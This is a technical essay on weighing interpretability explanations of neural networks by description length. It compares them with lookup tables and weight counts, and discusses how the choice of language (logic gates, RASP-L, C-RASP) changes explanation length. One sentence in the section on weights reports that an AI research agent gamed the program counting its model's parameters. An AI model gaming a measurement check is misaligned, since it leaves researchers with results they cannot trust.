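# Measuring the description length of a neural network explanation against the inputs it covers

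## What it means to weigh an explanation against the inputs it covers

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives good answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network follows, and reading the weights does not reveal it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, try to recover that rule and state it as an explanation. An explanation is an account of how the network produces its outputs, precise enough to predict them on a stated set of inputs called the input range.

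Some explanations of this kind are almost as long as a plain list of the network's answers, while others cover millions of inputs in a few lines. Comparing an explanation's length with the length of that list gives some evidence about whether the network is running a general algorithm, applying many narrow rules, or looking up stored answers. A general algorithm is one procedure that gives the right output on every input of a kind, however wide the range.

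A network might receive two whole numbers below some limit N and always return their sum. An investigator could explain its behaviour with a lookup table, which lists the output for every possible input without giving a rule that connects the entries. The table has N² entries, one for each ordered pair of numbers, so a limit ten times higher makes it a hundred times as long.

A different investigator might find many separate rules inside the network, such as "if both operands lie between 50 and 60, favour answers from 100 to 120". Such rules are heuristics, meaning that each helps on only some inputs and none determines the answer alone. For 53 + 54, this rule leaves 21 candidates. A rule about final digits (a 3 and a 4 give a 7) reduces them to 107 and 117, and a rule that favours answers under 110 when both operands are below 55 selects 107. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin,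 Reusch and colleagues (2024) call such a collection a "bag of heuristics" and report finding one in language models that do arithmetic. How quickly the number of rules grows with N depends on their type. The same final-digit rules work for any N. The number of rules about bands of answers grows in proportion to N, and the number of rules about pairs of operand bands grows with N², though one rule for each pair of ten-wide bands still makes only a hundredth as many rules as the table has entries.

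The network might also add the way children are taught to. It would add the rightmost digits, write down the last digit of the result, carry the rest, then move one place left and repeat. An explanation of this method contains the hundred sums of single digits and a short set of instructions. It stays almost the same when the inputs grow from two-digit to three-digit numbers, because the instruction "repeat until the digits run out" covers both.

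### Bits and code lengths

These lengths are measured in bits. Identifying one of two equally likely alternatives takes one bit, and identifying one of M equally likely alternatives takes log₂ M bits. When the alternatives are not equally likely, an efficient code gives shorter codewords to the likelier ones. A message with probability p then takes −log₂ p bits, so a message with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10 bits.

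The formula follows from the scarcity of short codewords. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, considers codes in which no codeword is the beginning of another, such as a = 0, b = 10, c = 11, so a reader always knows where each codeword ends. In any such code, the sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, where L is a codeword's length, is at most 1. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so each code corresponds to a probability distribution and vice versa. The description length of something, which is the number of bits needed to write it down in an agreed language, therefore also measures how probable that language makes it.

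In the addition example, two numbers below 100 have 199 possible sums, so each table entry takes log₂ 199, or about 7.6 bits. The carrying procedure may need to state the limit N. Grünwald gives a simple code that writes any positive integer N in about 2 log₂ N + 1 bits, without a maximum agreed beforehand.

| Numbers below | Pairs | Lookup table | Rules, one per pair of ten-wide bands | Stating the limit in the carrying procedure |
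|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 425 bits | 1 | 8 bits |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 76,000 bits | 100 | 14 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | about 11 million bits | 10,000 | 21 bits |

Suppose the instructions for carrying take 2,000 bits, though the figure depends on the language used to write them. Adding 425 bits for the single-digit sums brings the explanation to roughly 2,440 bits for numbers below 100, about 3% of the lookup table. For numbers below 1,000, the explanation grows by only 7 bits and falls to about 0.02% of the table for that range. For numbers below 10, the explanation is longer than the table because it contains the whole table plus the carrying instructions. A ratio measured at only one range can therefore mislead in either direction.

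A short description is informative because most things don't have one. Grünwald compares strings of 10,000 binary digits. A brief program can print "0001" repeated 2,500 times. A string with four times as many 0s as 1s, but no other pattern, can be compressed to about 7,200 bits. A record of fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed by much. The chance of saving more than k bits is below 2 to the power −k, so the chance of saving more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. This guarantee holds only if the description language is fixed before anyone sees the data, because someone choosing it afterwards could assign the codeword "1" to whatever data appeared.

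### Rules, exceptions and the minimum description length principle

Few rules fit perfectly, and a fair measure has to charge for the misfits. The statistician Jorma Rissanen supplied the idea. Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model assumed to have produced it, and proposed choosing the model that makes the description shortest. This is the minimum description length principle, or MDL. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace its oldest form to the same paper. That form is the two-part code, a message that first states a rule and then states what the rule leaves undetermined. For a hypothesis H and data D, the quantity to minimise is

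L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D | H) is the length of the data for a reader who already has the hypothesis. If H assigns probabilities to the data, L(D | H) is −log₂ P(D | H).

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of description length that suits questions and answers. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs, and the sender transmits only the outputs, so the inputs don't add to the description length. When this method is applied to explaining a network, the hypothesis is the explanation, and the outputs are the network's own answers, including its mistakes, rather than observations of the world as in ordinary statistics.

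*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) gives a small example of how to measure description length. Its data describe 14 Saturday mornings by outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and label each as suitable or unsuitable for some activity. Sending the 14 labels directly takes 14 bits.

The rule "unsuitable if humidity is high, otherwise suitable" is wrong on three of the seven mornings with high humidity. The sender first gives the number of exceptions, which the scheme caps at three in a group of seven, so choosing among 0, 1, 2 and 3 takes 2 bits. There are 35 ways to pick three mornings out of seven, so saying which three takes another log₂ 35, or 5.13 bits. The seven mornings with normal humidity contain one exception, which takes 2 + log₂ 7, or 4.81 bits. The exceptions take 11.94 bits altogether, about 2 bits fewer than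 the plain list. But the rule itself takes 7 bits to write in Quinlan and Rivest's code for decision trees, so the total is about 19 bits, which is more than the plain list takes.

A larger tree, with questions about outlook, humidity and wind, classifies all 14 mornings correctly. It takes 18.17 bits to describe, plus 5.59 bits to report that there are no exceptions. The total of 23.76 bits is almost 10 more than the plain list takes. Quinlan and Rivest conclude that, for so few rows, no tree with any questions in it shortens the description. But if 140 mornings obeyed the same tree in the same proportions, the tree would cover ten times as many mornings with the same accuracy and still take 18.17 bits. Reporting no exceptions would take about 19.3 bits, for a total of about 37.5 bits, compared with 140 for the list.

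The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program, in a given general-purpose programming language, that prints the object and then halts. No program can compute this length for every object, so in practice a measured length is an upper bound on the shortest possible one. It is the length of the shortest explanation found so far, and a shorter one may exist.

### Weights, function and explanation

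"The description length of a network" can refer to at least three quantities, and confusing them leads to wrong conclusions. Yang and colleagues point out that even in learning theory, where compression is a standard topic, some authors use "compression" to mean compressing a network's weights, while others mean compressing its internal representations.

A network with a million weights at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to write out, whether it adds perfectly or produces noise. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) improves on this by applying two-part codes to neural networks, with codeword lengths based on the architecture so that the hypotheses it favours get short codewords. The resulting length distinguishes simpler trained networks from more complex ones, but it does not describe the steps by which a network reaches its answers.

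A network's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, regardless of how it computes them. A network that stores every sum below N, one that uses a bag of heuristics that never errs, and one that carries digits all compute the same function on that range. "It returns the sum of the two numbers" is a short, true description of all three, but it doesn't distinguish them. The stored sums also compress well because they follow a simple pattern, even though the network that stores them doesn't use that pattern.

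An explanation has to describe the process inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, require a mechanistic explanation to refer to real entities within the model, to trace a step-by-step causal chain from input to output, and to make predictions that could turn out false. By that standard, neither "it adds" nor the carrying procedure explains the network with the stored table, although both predict every answer it gives. A correct explanation of that network has to include the table's entries.

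Listing all the weights meets the demand for accuracy. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) considers whether a network's full sequence of matrices might already count as its algorithm, but argues that such an explicit description is not informative in general. It proposes a test of succinctness instead. A program P has a succinct algorithm if P implements some algorithm A whose size is at most f(size of P). The choice of f determines how much compression the test requires.

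That test compares the explanation with the program. Comparing it with the lookup table can give a different result. The million-weight network above is some 200 times longer than the table of all sums below 100, so an explanation of 100,000 bits would be 160 times shorter than the network but still longer than the table. The table is the more relevant comparison for deciding whether a network has found a rule or stored its answers, since it shows how many bits are needed to cover the range without any rule.

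### The inference under examination

The measurement is interesting because of the claim that if an explanation correctly describes how a network produces its outputs over some input range, and is far shorter than the lookup table for that range, then the network is running a general algorithm.

Part of the claim is well supported. Because so few objects have short descriptions in a language fixed beforehand, a short explanation that predicts thousands of outputs has almost certainly picked up a real regularity. But this counting argument covers only the inputs in the range, and "general" refers to inputs outside it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) makes the same distinction, using the example of a network that judges whether objects are the same or different. Showing how the network's internal states carry out the algorithm is enough to explain one precisely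 delimited mapping from inputs to outputs. That the network has a general algorithm for sameness is a further hypothesis, which predicts that the same procedure will work on a new version of the task with unfamiliar shapes. If it fails there, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness does so, at best, within a limited domain.

MDL does not close this gap by itself. Grünwald defends preferring short hypotheses as a strategy for learning from limited data, and rejects the claim that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The strategy can also select a less accurate hypothesis. Quinlan and Rivest compared their shortest-description trees with those from C4, a strong method of the time, on new cases from six datasets. On two of the datasets, their trees were much smaller than C4's but had higher error rates (17.9% against 13.6%, and 20.5% against 14.9%). Quinlan and Rivest suspected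 inefficiencies in their encoding. When they gave the description length of exceptions double weight, the trees grew larger and the error rates fell to 11.5% and 13.5%.

The evidence for neural networks is more encouraging, though it concerns their weights rather than explanations of them. Yang and colleagues encoded the training labels in blocks, using the network trained on the earlier blocks to encode each new one, and measured how many more bits this took than encoding all the labels with the finished network. They prove that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, this excess on average bounds the description length of the trained weights. In their experiments on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the excess had a correlation of 0.9 or higher with the gap between performance on training data and on new data. They also note that researchers still dispute whether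 reasoning from simplicity holds for networks with far more weights than training examples.

New images from the same collection are only a mild test. A harder one is to give 4,711 + 2,908 to a network trained to add numbers below 100. If a network had a short and accurate explanation for every pair below 100 but gave wrong answers as soon as the numbers grew longer, it would be a counterexample to the claim.

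## Fixing the behaviour and the input range, and sizing the lookup table

Before looking for such a counterexample, the investigator has to choose what counts as an output, how much each input matters and how many mistakes the explanation may make. Without these choices, "accurate" and "short" have no fixed meaning. The choices also set the length of the lookup table, so the same explanation can succeed under one set of choices and fail under another.

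### Explaining the outputs or explaining the success

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs. A rule that always gives the true maximum leaves little out if the aim is to explain why such a network succeeds, but it fails on about 13,400 inputs if the aim is to explain what the network actually outputs. Recording which inputs those are takes about 157,000 bits, and recording the wrong answers takes another 80,000, for a total nearly as long as the network's own weights. The errors may follow a pattern that would shorten the list, but then the explanation has to include the pattern.

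Interpretability researchers pursue both aims, often under the name faithfulness. They measure the faithfulness of a circuit, a subset of a network's components said to carry out a task, by disabling everything else and seeing how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, point out that some researchers use faithfulness to find the parts that help performance, while others look for any part that affects it, for better or worse. They consider both goals valid and give each its own score. Suppose a circuit favours the right answer 1.2 times as strongly as the whole network does, because the disabled parts favoured wrong answers. The extra 0.2 improves the performance score but worsens the other, which measures distance from the whole network.

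Distance from the whole network suits description length better, because the network's mistakes are part of the data. Nikankin and colleagues, however, used only arithmetic prompts that the language model completed correctly, so that their circuit would contain only components responsible for correct answers. That choice is reasonable for their question, but it excludes the model's errors from the input range.

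Keeping only correct answers leaves out more inputs for some models than for others. On addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, Mueller and colleagues measured accuracies of 96% and 88% for Llama-3.1 8B, but 65% and 43% for the smaller Gemma-2 2B. For Gemma, this would discard over a third of the additions, and those errors might help to distinguish a faulty carrying procedure from a bag of heuristics.

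A network's output can also mean either its top answer or the probabilities it assigns to all possible answers. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size on four language tasks. On one set of prompts, they scored how closely each circuit's probabilities matched those of the intact network. On another set, they counted how often the circuit gave the network's answer, right or wrong, except in one task where they counted any valid answer. Among circuits found by four automatic search methods, the circuit with the better probability score did worse on the answer count in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

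Geng and colleagues attribute part of this mismatch to the test, since disabling most of a network gives the remaining parts unusual inputs. But they also note that a small change in probabilities can flip a close decision, while a larger change elsewhere may not change the answer. An explanation that predicts answers well may therefore predict probabilities badly, so its author needs to state which one it is meant to predict.

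### Input probabilities and the error allowance

Gross and colleagues treat all four-number inputs as equally likely, and note that their method extends to other distributions if each group of inputs is weighted by its probability. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes networks whose inputs are real numbers drawn from a bell curve. Those networks have no finite lookup table unless the inputs are rounded. ARC instead tries to explain one figure, the network's accuracy on that distribution, which is 95.3% for a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers.

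A short table can be accurate when some inputs are much more common than others. If 1% of the inputs account for 90% of what a network receives, a table of only those inputs, with a fixed answer for the rest, is right at least 90% of the time. It is also about a hundredth as long as the full table, provided the reader knows which inputs are common. An explanation that is allowed to be wrong 10% of the time should be compared with this short table. When all inputs are equally likely, the allowance shortens the table much less, because leaving out 1% of the entries saves only about 1% of the bits.

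An average error can also hide serious failures. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits on a million combinations of inputs each. They compared each circuit's probabilities with the full network's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ. One circuit completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name. Its average divergence was 5.15 and its worst was 14.64, and it failed most strongly when the object was a kiss or a necklace. A circuit for choosing a later year than a given one did better. Its top answer matched the full network's even in its ten worst cases.

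An error allowance should therefore limit bad cases as well as the average. When the range is too large to check in full, random sampling can bound a percentile of the error. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 independent samples are enough to bound the 95th percentile with 95% confidence, using the sample's 96th percentile as the bound. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence takes about 31,000 samples, and neither sample size bounds the error on the worst input.

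### The plain table and fairer versions of it

With the outputs and inputs settled, the length of the plain table follows from a count. The essay *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* observes that an operation on two numbers, each with N possible values, is an N × N table, so there are N^(N²) such operations if the result also has N possible values. Picking out one of them takes N² log₂ N bits. In general, for n inputs and M possible outputs,

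length of the plain table = n × log₂ M.

M has to include every output the network can produce. A language model asked for a sum might reply with a word, but one extra symbol for "anything else" covers such replies and hardly changes the length.

This table is too weak a baseline. If a network screens a million records and answers "no" to 99% of them, the plain table takes one bit per record, or a million bits. An account consisting of "always no" and a list of the 10,000 exceptions takes about 81,000 bits. That is 12 times shorter than the table, but it doesn't describe what makes the network answer "yes".

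A fairer table takes advantage of the same imbalance. It can store a default answer and the exceptions to it, as in Quinlan and Rivest's scheme. More generally, it can give shorter codewords to commoner outputs. If output y makes up a fraction p(y) of the entries, the average codeword then needs about

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

bits, a quantity called the entropy of the outputs, and the whole table takes n × H bits plus a short statement of the frequencies. For the screening network this also comes to about 81,000 bits. When all outputs are equally common, H equals log₂ M and entropy coding saves nothing.

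Symmetry can also shrink the table. If a network always gives the same answer for a + b and b + a, the table can store just one order, which removes almost half the entries. An investigator has to check this on the network's real outputs, because a network can answer 3 + 5 correctly but get 5 + 3 wrong, and each such disagreement needs an extra entry.

Sometimes the input range already accounts for the symmetry. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the networks learned addition modulo 113 (totals wrap round to 0 after 112) using only pairs whose first number was larger. That range has 6,328 pairs, so its plain table is about half as long as the table for all pairs, and halving it again for symmetry would be a mistake.

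A lookup table that is allowed too much structure no longer works as a baseline. In the table for addition modulo 113, each row is the row above shifted by one place. A table that used this fact would need only its first row, about 770 bits, and an instruction to keep shifting. That instruction is a rule for adding, so this would be a rival explanation. Strictly, even symmetry is a rule connecting entries. It is reasonable to report the plain table, the entropy-coded table and any version that uses a symmetry, with the symmetry named. An explanation that is shorter than the plain table but not the others may have captured only which outputs are most common or that the order of the inputs doesn't matter.

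### Three tables

Addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.82 bits, so the plain lookup table takes about 87,000 bits. Every answer occurs equally often, so entropy coding doesn't shorten the table. Ignoring the order of the two numbers reduces the table to 6,441 pairs, which take about 44,000 bits.

The vocabulary of Llama3-8B, one of the models Nikankin and colleagues studied, sets the input range for ordinary addition. The model reads each whole number from 0 to 1,000 as a single token, the unit in which language models process text, and the researchers kept both operands and the result within that range. This leaves 501,501 ordered pairs. With 1,001 possible sums at 9.97 bits each, the plain table takes about 5.0 million bits. Entropy coding saves only 3%, even though large sums are more common than small ones (1,001 pairs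 add up to 1,000 and only one adds up to 0). Ignoring operand order as well reduces the table to about 2.4 million bits. These figures assume that the model always adds correctly. Where its mistakes depend on operand order, the table that ignores order would need extra bits to record them.

For the maximum of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. A plain lookup table that stores each answer in 6 bits takes about 101 million bits. High maxima are much more common than low ones, so entropy coding reduces the average to about 5.1 bits per answer and the total to about 85 million. A description could therefore be about 15 million bits shorter than the plain table by using answer frequencies alone, without capturing how answers depend on inputs.

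Ignoring order makes a much larger difference. Four numbers usually have 24 arrangements with the same maximum, so only 766,480 cases remain. They take 4.6 million bits at 6 bits each, or about 3.9 million with entropy coding. Someone who had discovered only that order doesn't matter could claim a 22-fold compression of the plain table.

| Task | Inputs | Plain table (bits) | Entropy-coded (bits) | Entropy-coded, ignoring order (bits) | Weights of a network that does it (bits) |
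|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 12,769 | 87,000 | 87,000 | 44,000 | 7.3 million |
| Addition, operands and sum from 0 to 1,000 | 501,501 | 5.0 million | 4.9 million | 2.4 million | 128 billion |
| Maximum of four numbers from 0 to 63 | 16.8 million | 101 million | 85 million | 3.9 million | 266,000 |

### The weights as a second baseline

The last column matters because anyone who has the weights and the code for running the network can print the whole table, errors included.

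The max-of-four network has 8,320 weights: 2,048 that turn its 64 possible numbers into internal signals, 128 for the four positions, 4,096 in its attention mechanism (which combines information from different positions) and 2,048 that produce the output. At 32 bits each, they take about 266,000 bits, which is about 380 times shorter than the plain table and 15 times shorter than the most compressed version above. Gross and colleagues trained each network on 384,000 random sequences, and a list of the answers alone would take 2.3 million bits. The weights can't hold such a list, so the network must be using some regularity. That regularity could be a single procedure or a moderate number of narrow rules, and the weight count doesn't show which. Gross and colleagues had to examine the weights themselves to find that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it.

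Modular addition gives the opposite comparison. The usual network, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), is a one-layer transformer with internal signals of 128 numbers and 512 hidden neurons. These dimensions give 226,816 weights, counting biases and the token for the equals sign. *Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) reports 211,456 for the same architecture at modulus 53, and the 60 extra tokens needed for modulus 113 account exactly for the difference. At 32 bits each, the weights take 7.3 million bits, 83 times as many as the plain table. Even at one bit each, they would take more bits than the table.

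A network of that size could store every answer many times over, and early in training it does something close to storing them. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on 30% of the pairs, and it soon answered those correctly while doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The number of weights stayed the same throughout training, but the finished network adds using sines and cosines.

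The comparison is even less meaningful for a language model. Llama3-8B has about 8 billion weights, or 128 billion bits at 16 bits each, which is roughly 26,000 times the size of the addition table. But those weights also encode everything else the model can do, and nobody knows how to divide the bits among its abilities.

Very low parameter counts also need care. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an AI research agent designed a transformer with five parameters that adds two 10-digit numbers. It passed all 10,010 test additions. A full lookup table for this range would take around 3 × 10²¹ bits. But much of the information in the design is outside the five parameters, for instance in a position signal that repeats every 11 steps and a gate built to handle carrying, so the parameter count omits it. In its next session, the agent gamed the program that counted parameters.

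Whether the weights are longer or shorter than the lookup table can depend on what counts as an output. For the modular addition network, a table of the scores for all 113 possible answers to each input, at 32 bits per score, takes 46 million bits. That is about six times the length of the weights, but the weights are 83 times the length of a table that stores only the top answers. Gross and colleagues also count every score in their brute-force baseline, which has 64 scores for each input, or 2³⁰ numbers in all.

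So we can't tell from the raw number of weights whether a network runs a general algorithm, but that number is still worth reporting beside the table, because either one can be the stricter test. A million-bit explanation of the max-of-four network would be 100 times shorter than the plain table, but almost four times longer than the weights. ARC applies a similar limit, counting a network as fully understood only if the explanation uses no more bits than training needed to select that network. The bits in the weights are an upper bound on that number. Checking a deep network's behaviour one region of inputs at a time would far exceed this limit, even if every check were correct.

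## Choosing the language in which the explanation is written

The length of a lookup table follows from the number of inputs and outputs, but an explanation has no length until someone chooses a reference language, in which the investigator writes and measures both the explanation and the table. A bad choice can make any explanation arbitrarily short. For example, the network that adds modulo 113 has a lookup table of about 87,000 bits. If the symbol T stands for that whole table in the reference language, the explanation "T" is one symbol long and predicts every output, but it contains no rule.

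Even a general-purpose language can be designed to give a chosen output a very short description. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do this by making one change to any such language, so that one very short program runs a long program of the designer's choice. The new language can still express every computation. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with the complexity of short sequences, makes the general point that for any given sequence there is a machine on which that sequence is as simple as possible.

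### How far two languages can disagree

The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, sets a limit to this freedom. It applies to universal languages, meaning those that can express any computation. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives Python, C and Lisp as examples, along with less obvious ones such as Conway's Game of Life and Minecraft. Let K_U(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x (the length of its shortest program) in language U. For any two universal languages U and V there is a constant c, the same for every x, such that

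|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses a translator, a program in U that reads and runs programs in V, which exists because U is universal. Placing this translator in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the translator's length. A translator in the other direction gives the other half of the inequality, and c is the length of the longer translator. The argument also works for explanations that are not the shortest possible, so any 2,000-bit explanation in V has a translation of at most 2,000 + c bits in U.

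The size of c depends partly on how the language is indicated. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, number all programming languages and indicate language number e by writing e zeros and a 1 in front of the program. For language number 1,000,000, this prefix takes 1,000,001 bits. They also describe a more compact way of marking where the number ends, which reduces the prefix to 41 bits.

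The translator can also be long. The *Lecture Notes* include a code for Turing machines, simple abstract computers that follow a list of rules. In that code, a machine with 20 states and 40 rules takes 820 bits. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov expected description lengths in "reasonable" languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands. He also doubted that anyone could single out one language without being arbitrary.

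A few hundred bits can be more than the whole length of an explanation, though they hardly matter for the text of *War and Peace*, which was Kolmogorov's example, or for a table of additions that takes 5 million bits. Quinlan and Rivest's larger decision tree took only 18 bits to describe. Suppose explanation A takes 60 bits in one language, its rival B takes 90, and each translator takes 200. In the other language, A could take as many as 260 bits and B only a few, so the theorem doesn't determine which explanation is shorter.

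### Parity in restricted languages

The theorem does not cover languages that are not universal, and many explanations of networks use such languages, including circuit diagrams, decision trees and lists of rules. Switching between them can change how fast the length of an explanation grows, as well as adding a constant to it.

The parity function shows how large the effect can be. It takes a string of bits and outputs 1 if the number of 1s is odd. For 16 bits, its lookup table has 65,536 one-bit entries.

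An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Computing the parity of 16 bits takes 15 XOR gates, one to combine the first two bits and one more for each remaining bit. If the language has only AND, OR and NOT, each XOR becomes (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), which takes three gates if NOT is free. The circuit then needs 45 gates.

A circuit can feed one gate's result to several others, but a formula must repeat the expression for that result each time it is used. Formula size is usually measured by the number of leaves, which are mentions of input bits. If we split a bit string into halves with parities f and g, the parity of the whole is (f AND NOT g) OR (NOT f AND g). Each half appears twice, so doubling the number of bits multiplies the number of leaves by four. One bit takes one leaf, so 2, 4, 8 and 16 bits take 4, 16, 64 and 256 leaves.

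The most restricted language here is a list of conjunctions, which are rules such as "bit 1 is 1 and bit 2 is 0 and bit 3 is 0". The output is 1 if any rule applies. Flipping a single bit always changes the parity, so a rule that left out any bit would also apply to inputs with even parity, where the output should be 0. Each rule must therefore specify all 16 bits, which means it covers only one input. Half of the inputs have odd parity, so the list has 32,768 rules. At 16 bits per rule, it takes 524,288 bits, eight times as many as the lookup table.

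| Language | Parity of 16 bits | Parity of 32 bits | Growth with n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit with XOR gates | 15 gates | 31 gates | n − 1 |
| Circuit with AND, OR and free NOT | 45 gates | 93 gates | 3(n − 1) |
| Formula with AND, OR and NOT | 256 leaves | 1,024 leaves | n² (n a power of two) |
| List of conjunctions | 32,768 rules | 2.1 billion rules | 2^(n−1) |
| Lookup table | 65,536 entries | 4.3 billion entries | 2ⁿ |

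A language with loops does better than any of these. The program "start with 0, flip it at every 1, and stop at the end of the string" works for every n without getting longer. So an investigator could describe the same behaviour as a general algorithm or as something worse than a stored table, depending only on the language.

No language is neutral by being weaker than all the others, because which language is weaker depends on the function being described. A list of conjunctions can express "is any of the 16 bits a 1?" with 16 one-condition rules. In a second language, rules can only test whether bits are 1, and the output is 1 when an odd number of rules apply. Parity takes 16 rules in that language, but "is any bit a 1?" takes 65,535, one for every non-empty set of bits.

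### Logic gates and general-purpose languages

An investigator who chooses logic gates has to declare which gates are available and how many bits each one adds to the explanation's length. In a worked example of surprise accounting, its method of scoring explanations, ARC counts one bit for the fact that a certain gate is an OR gate. This number comes from a reference class, a set of possible circuits from which ARC treats the actual circuit as a random draw. In this class, every two-input gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and every input wire is equally likely to have or lack a NOT.

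One reader objected that specifying each gate also takes bits, and another suggested using a single bit to declare the gate set for the whole circuit. The ARC researchers replied that their choice was somewhat arbitrary and that this was an obstacle to formalizing the method. They were preparing a paper on the subject but said the core issue remained unresolved. They also want to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, which would give the investigator even more freedom.

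When an explanation is written as a circuit of gates, readers can see every step and how much it adds to the description length. But circuits have no loops, so a procedure that works on inputs of any length needs a separate circuit for each length.

A general-purpose programming language has loops, and the invariance theorem applies to it, but some steps that are short to write in it are hard for a network to carry out. In C, one call to the function atoi turns a string of digits into a number. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) left this function out of the language they designed for transformers in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, because it is unclear whether a transformer can read decimal numbers of every length with a single algorithm. The loop for parity has a similar problem. An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, so in one pass it can't repeat a step as many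 times as there are bits. A Python loop might predict all the network's answers up to some length, but it couldn't correctly describe how a single pass produces them.

### RASP, RASP-L and C-RASP

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed the programming language RASP in 2021 so that short programs would correspond to computations that are easy for transformers. A RASP program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. Some operations act on each position separately, like a transformer's feed-forward layers, and others gather information from selected positions, like attention. RASP has no loops or branches.

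Zhou and colleagues considered RASP too permissive as a guide to what transformers learn, because it allows arbitrarily complicated operations at each position and arithmetic on position numbers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, uses only 8-bit integers. A RASP-L program can compare positions or move to a neighbouring one, but it can't halve a position number, for example. Zhou and colleagues then proposed that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data, which is a version of the MDL principle. If that program also works on longer inputs, the transformer should too, an ability called length generalization.

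Zhou and colleagues tested this by training transformers on short sequences and giving them longer ones. Four tasks had short RASP-L programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a string without repeated symbols. Transformers generalized well on all four. For example, those trained to count were almost perfect at length 150 when their training sequences went up to length 60 or more. Zhou and colleagues could not write short programs for addition, parity or copying with repeats, and transformers generalized poorly on these. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once the inputs were five or more tokens longer than in training.

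Zhou and colleagues also changed the length of the program for a single task, which is stronger evidence because a comparison between different tasks leaves room for other explanations. If a model writes a sum starting from the last digit, it can work out each carry from the digit it has just written, which makes the RASP-L program much shorter. Most models trained this way on sums of more than 40 digits, with labels to mark matching digits, could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole number. Models that used the same labels but wrote the digits in the usual order failed on these long carries until they were trained on data with a wider range of carry lengths.

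In these experiments, the researchers judged shortness by whether they could write a simple program, and did not count bits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. It suggests that large, randomly initialised transformers mix many computations together, so a network might not readily find a short RASP program even if one exists. Its theory also predicts that some ordinary transformers can learn the parity of a whole input, although RASP-L has no short program for it.

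The choice of basic operations matters as much here as it did for gates. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) adds loops to RASP-L so that copying, parity and addition can all be written as programs. It also trains networks that repeat the same layers for a number of steps that depends on the problem, and these generalized to longer inputs better than the baselines. A loop is a reasonable primitive for explaining such a network because the network itself repeats its layers.

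In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a more exactly defined language, C-RASP. Its programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, add or subtract the counts, and compare them. Checking whether a string has more a's than b's, for example, takes one comparison. Because the definition is exact, they could prove that some tasks, including parity, have no C-RASP program. For a set of 17 regular languages (sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise), they found programs for 13 and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalized to lengths of 101 to 150 on the 13 and failed on the four. The accompanying theorem applies to an idealised learner that fits every short input perfectly and prefers simple networks, not to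 ordinary training.

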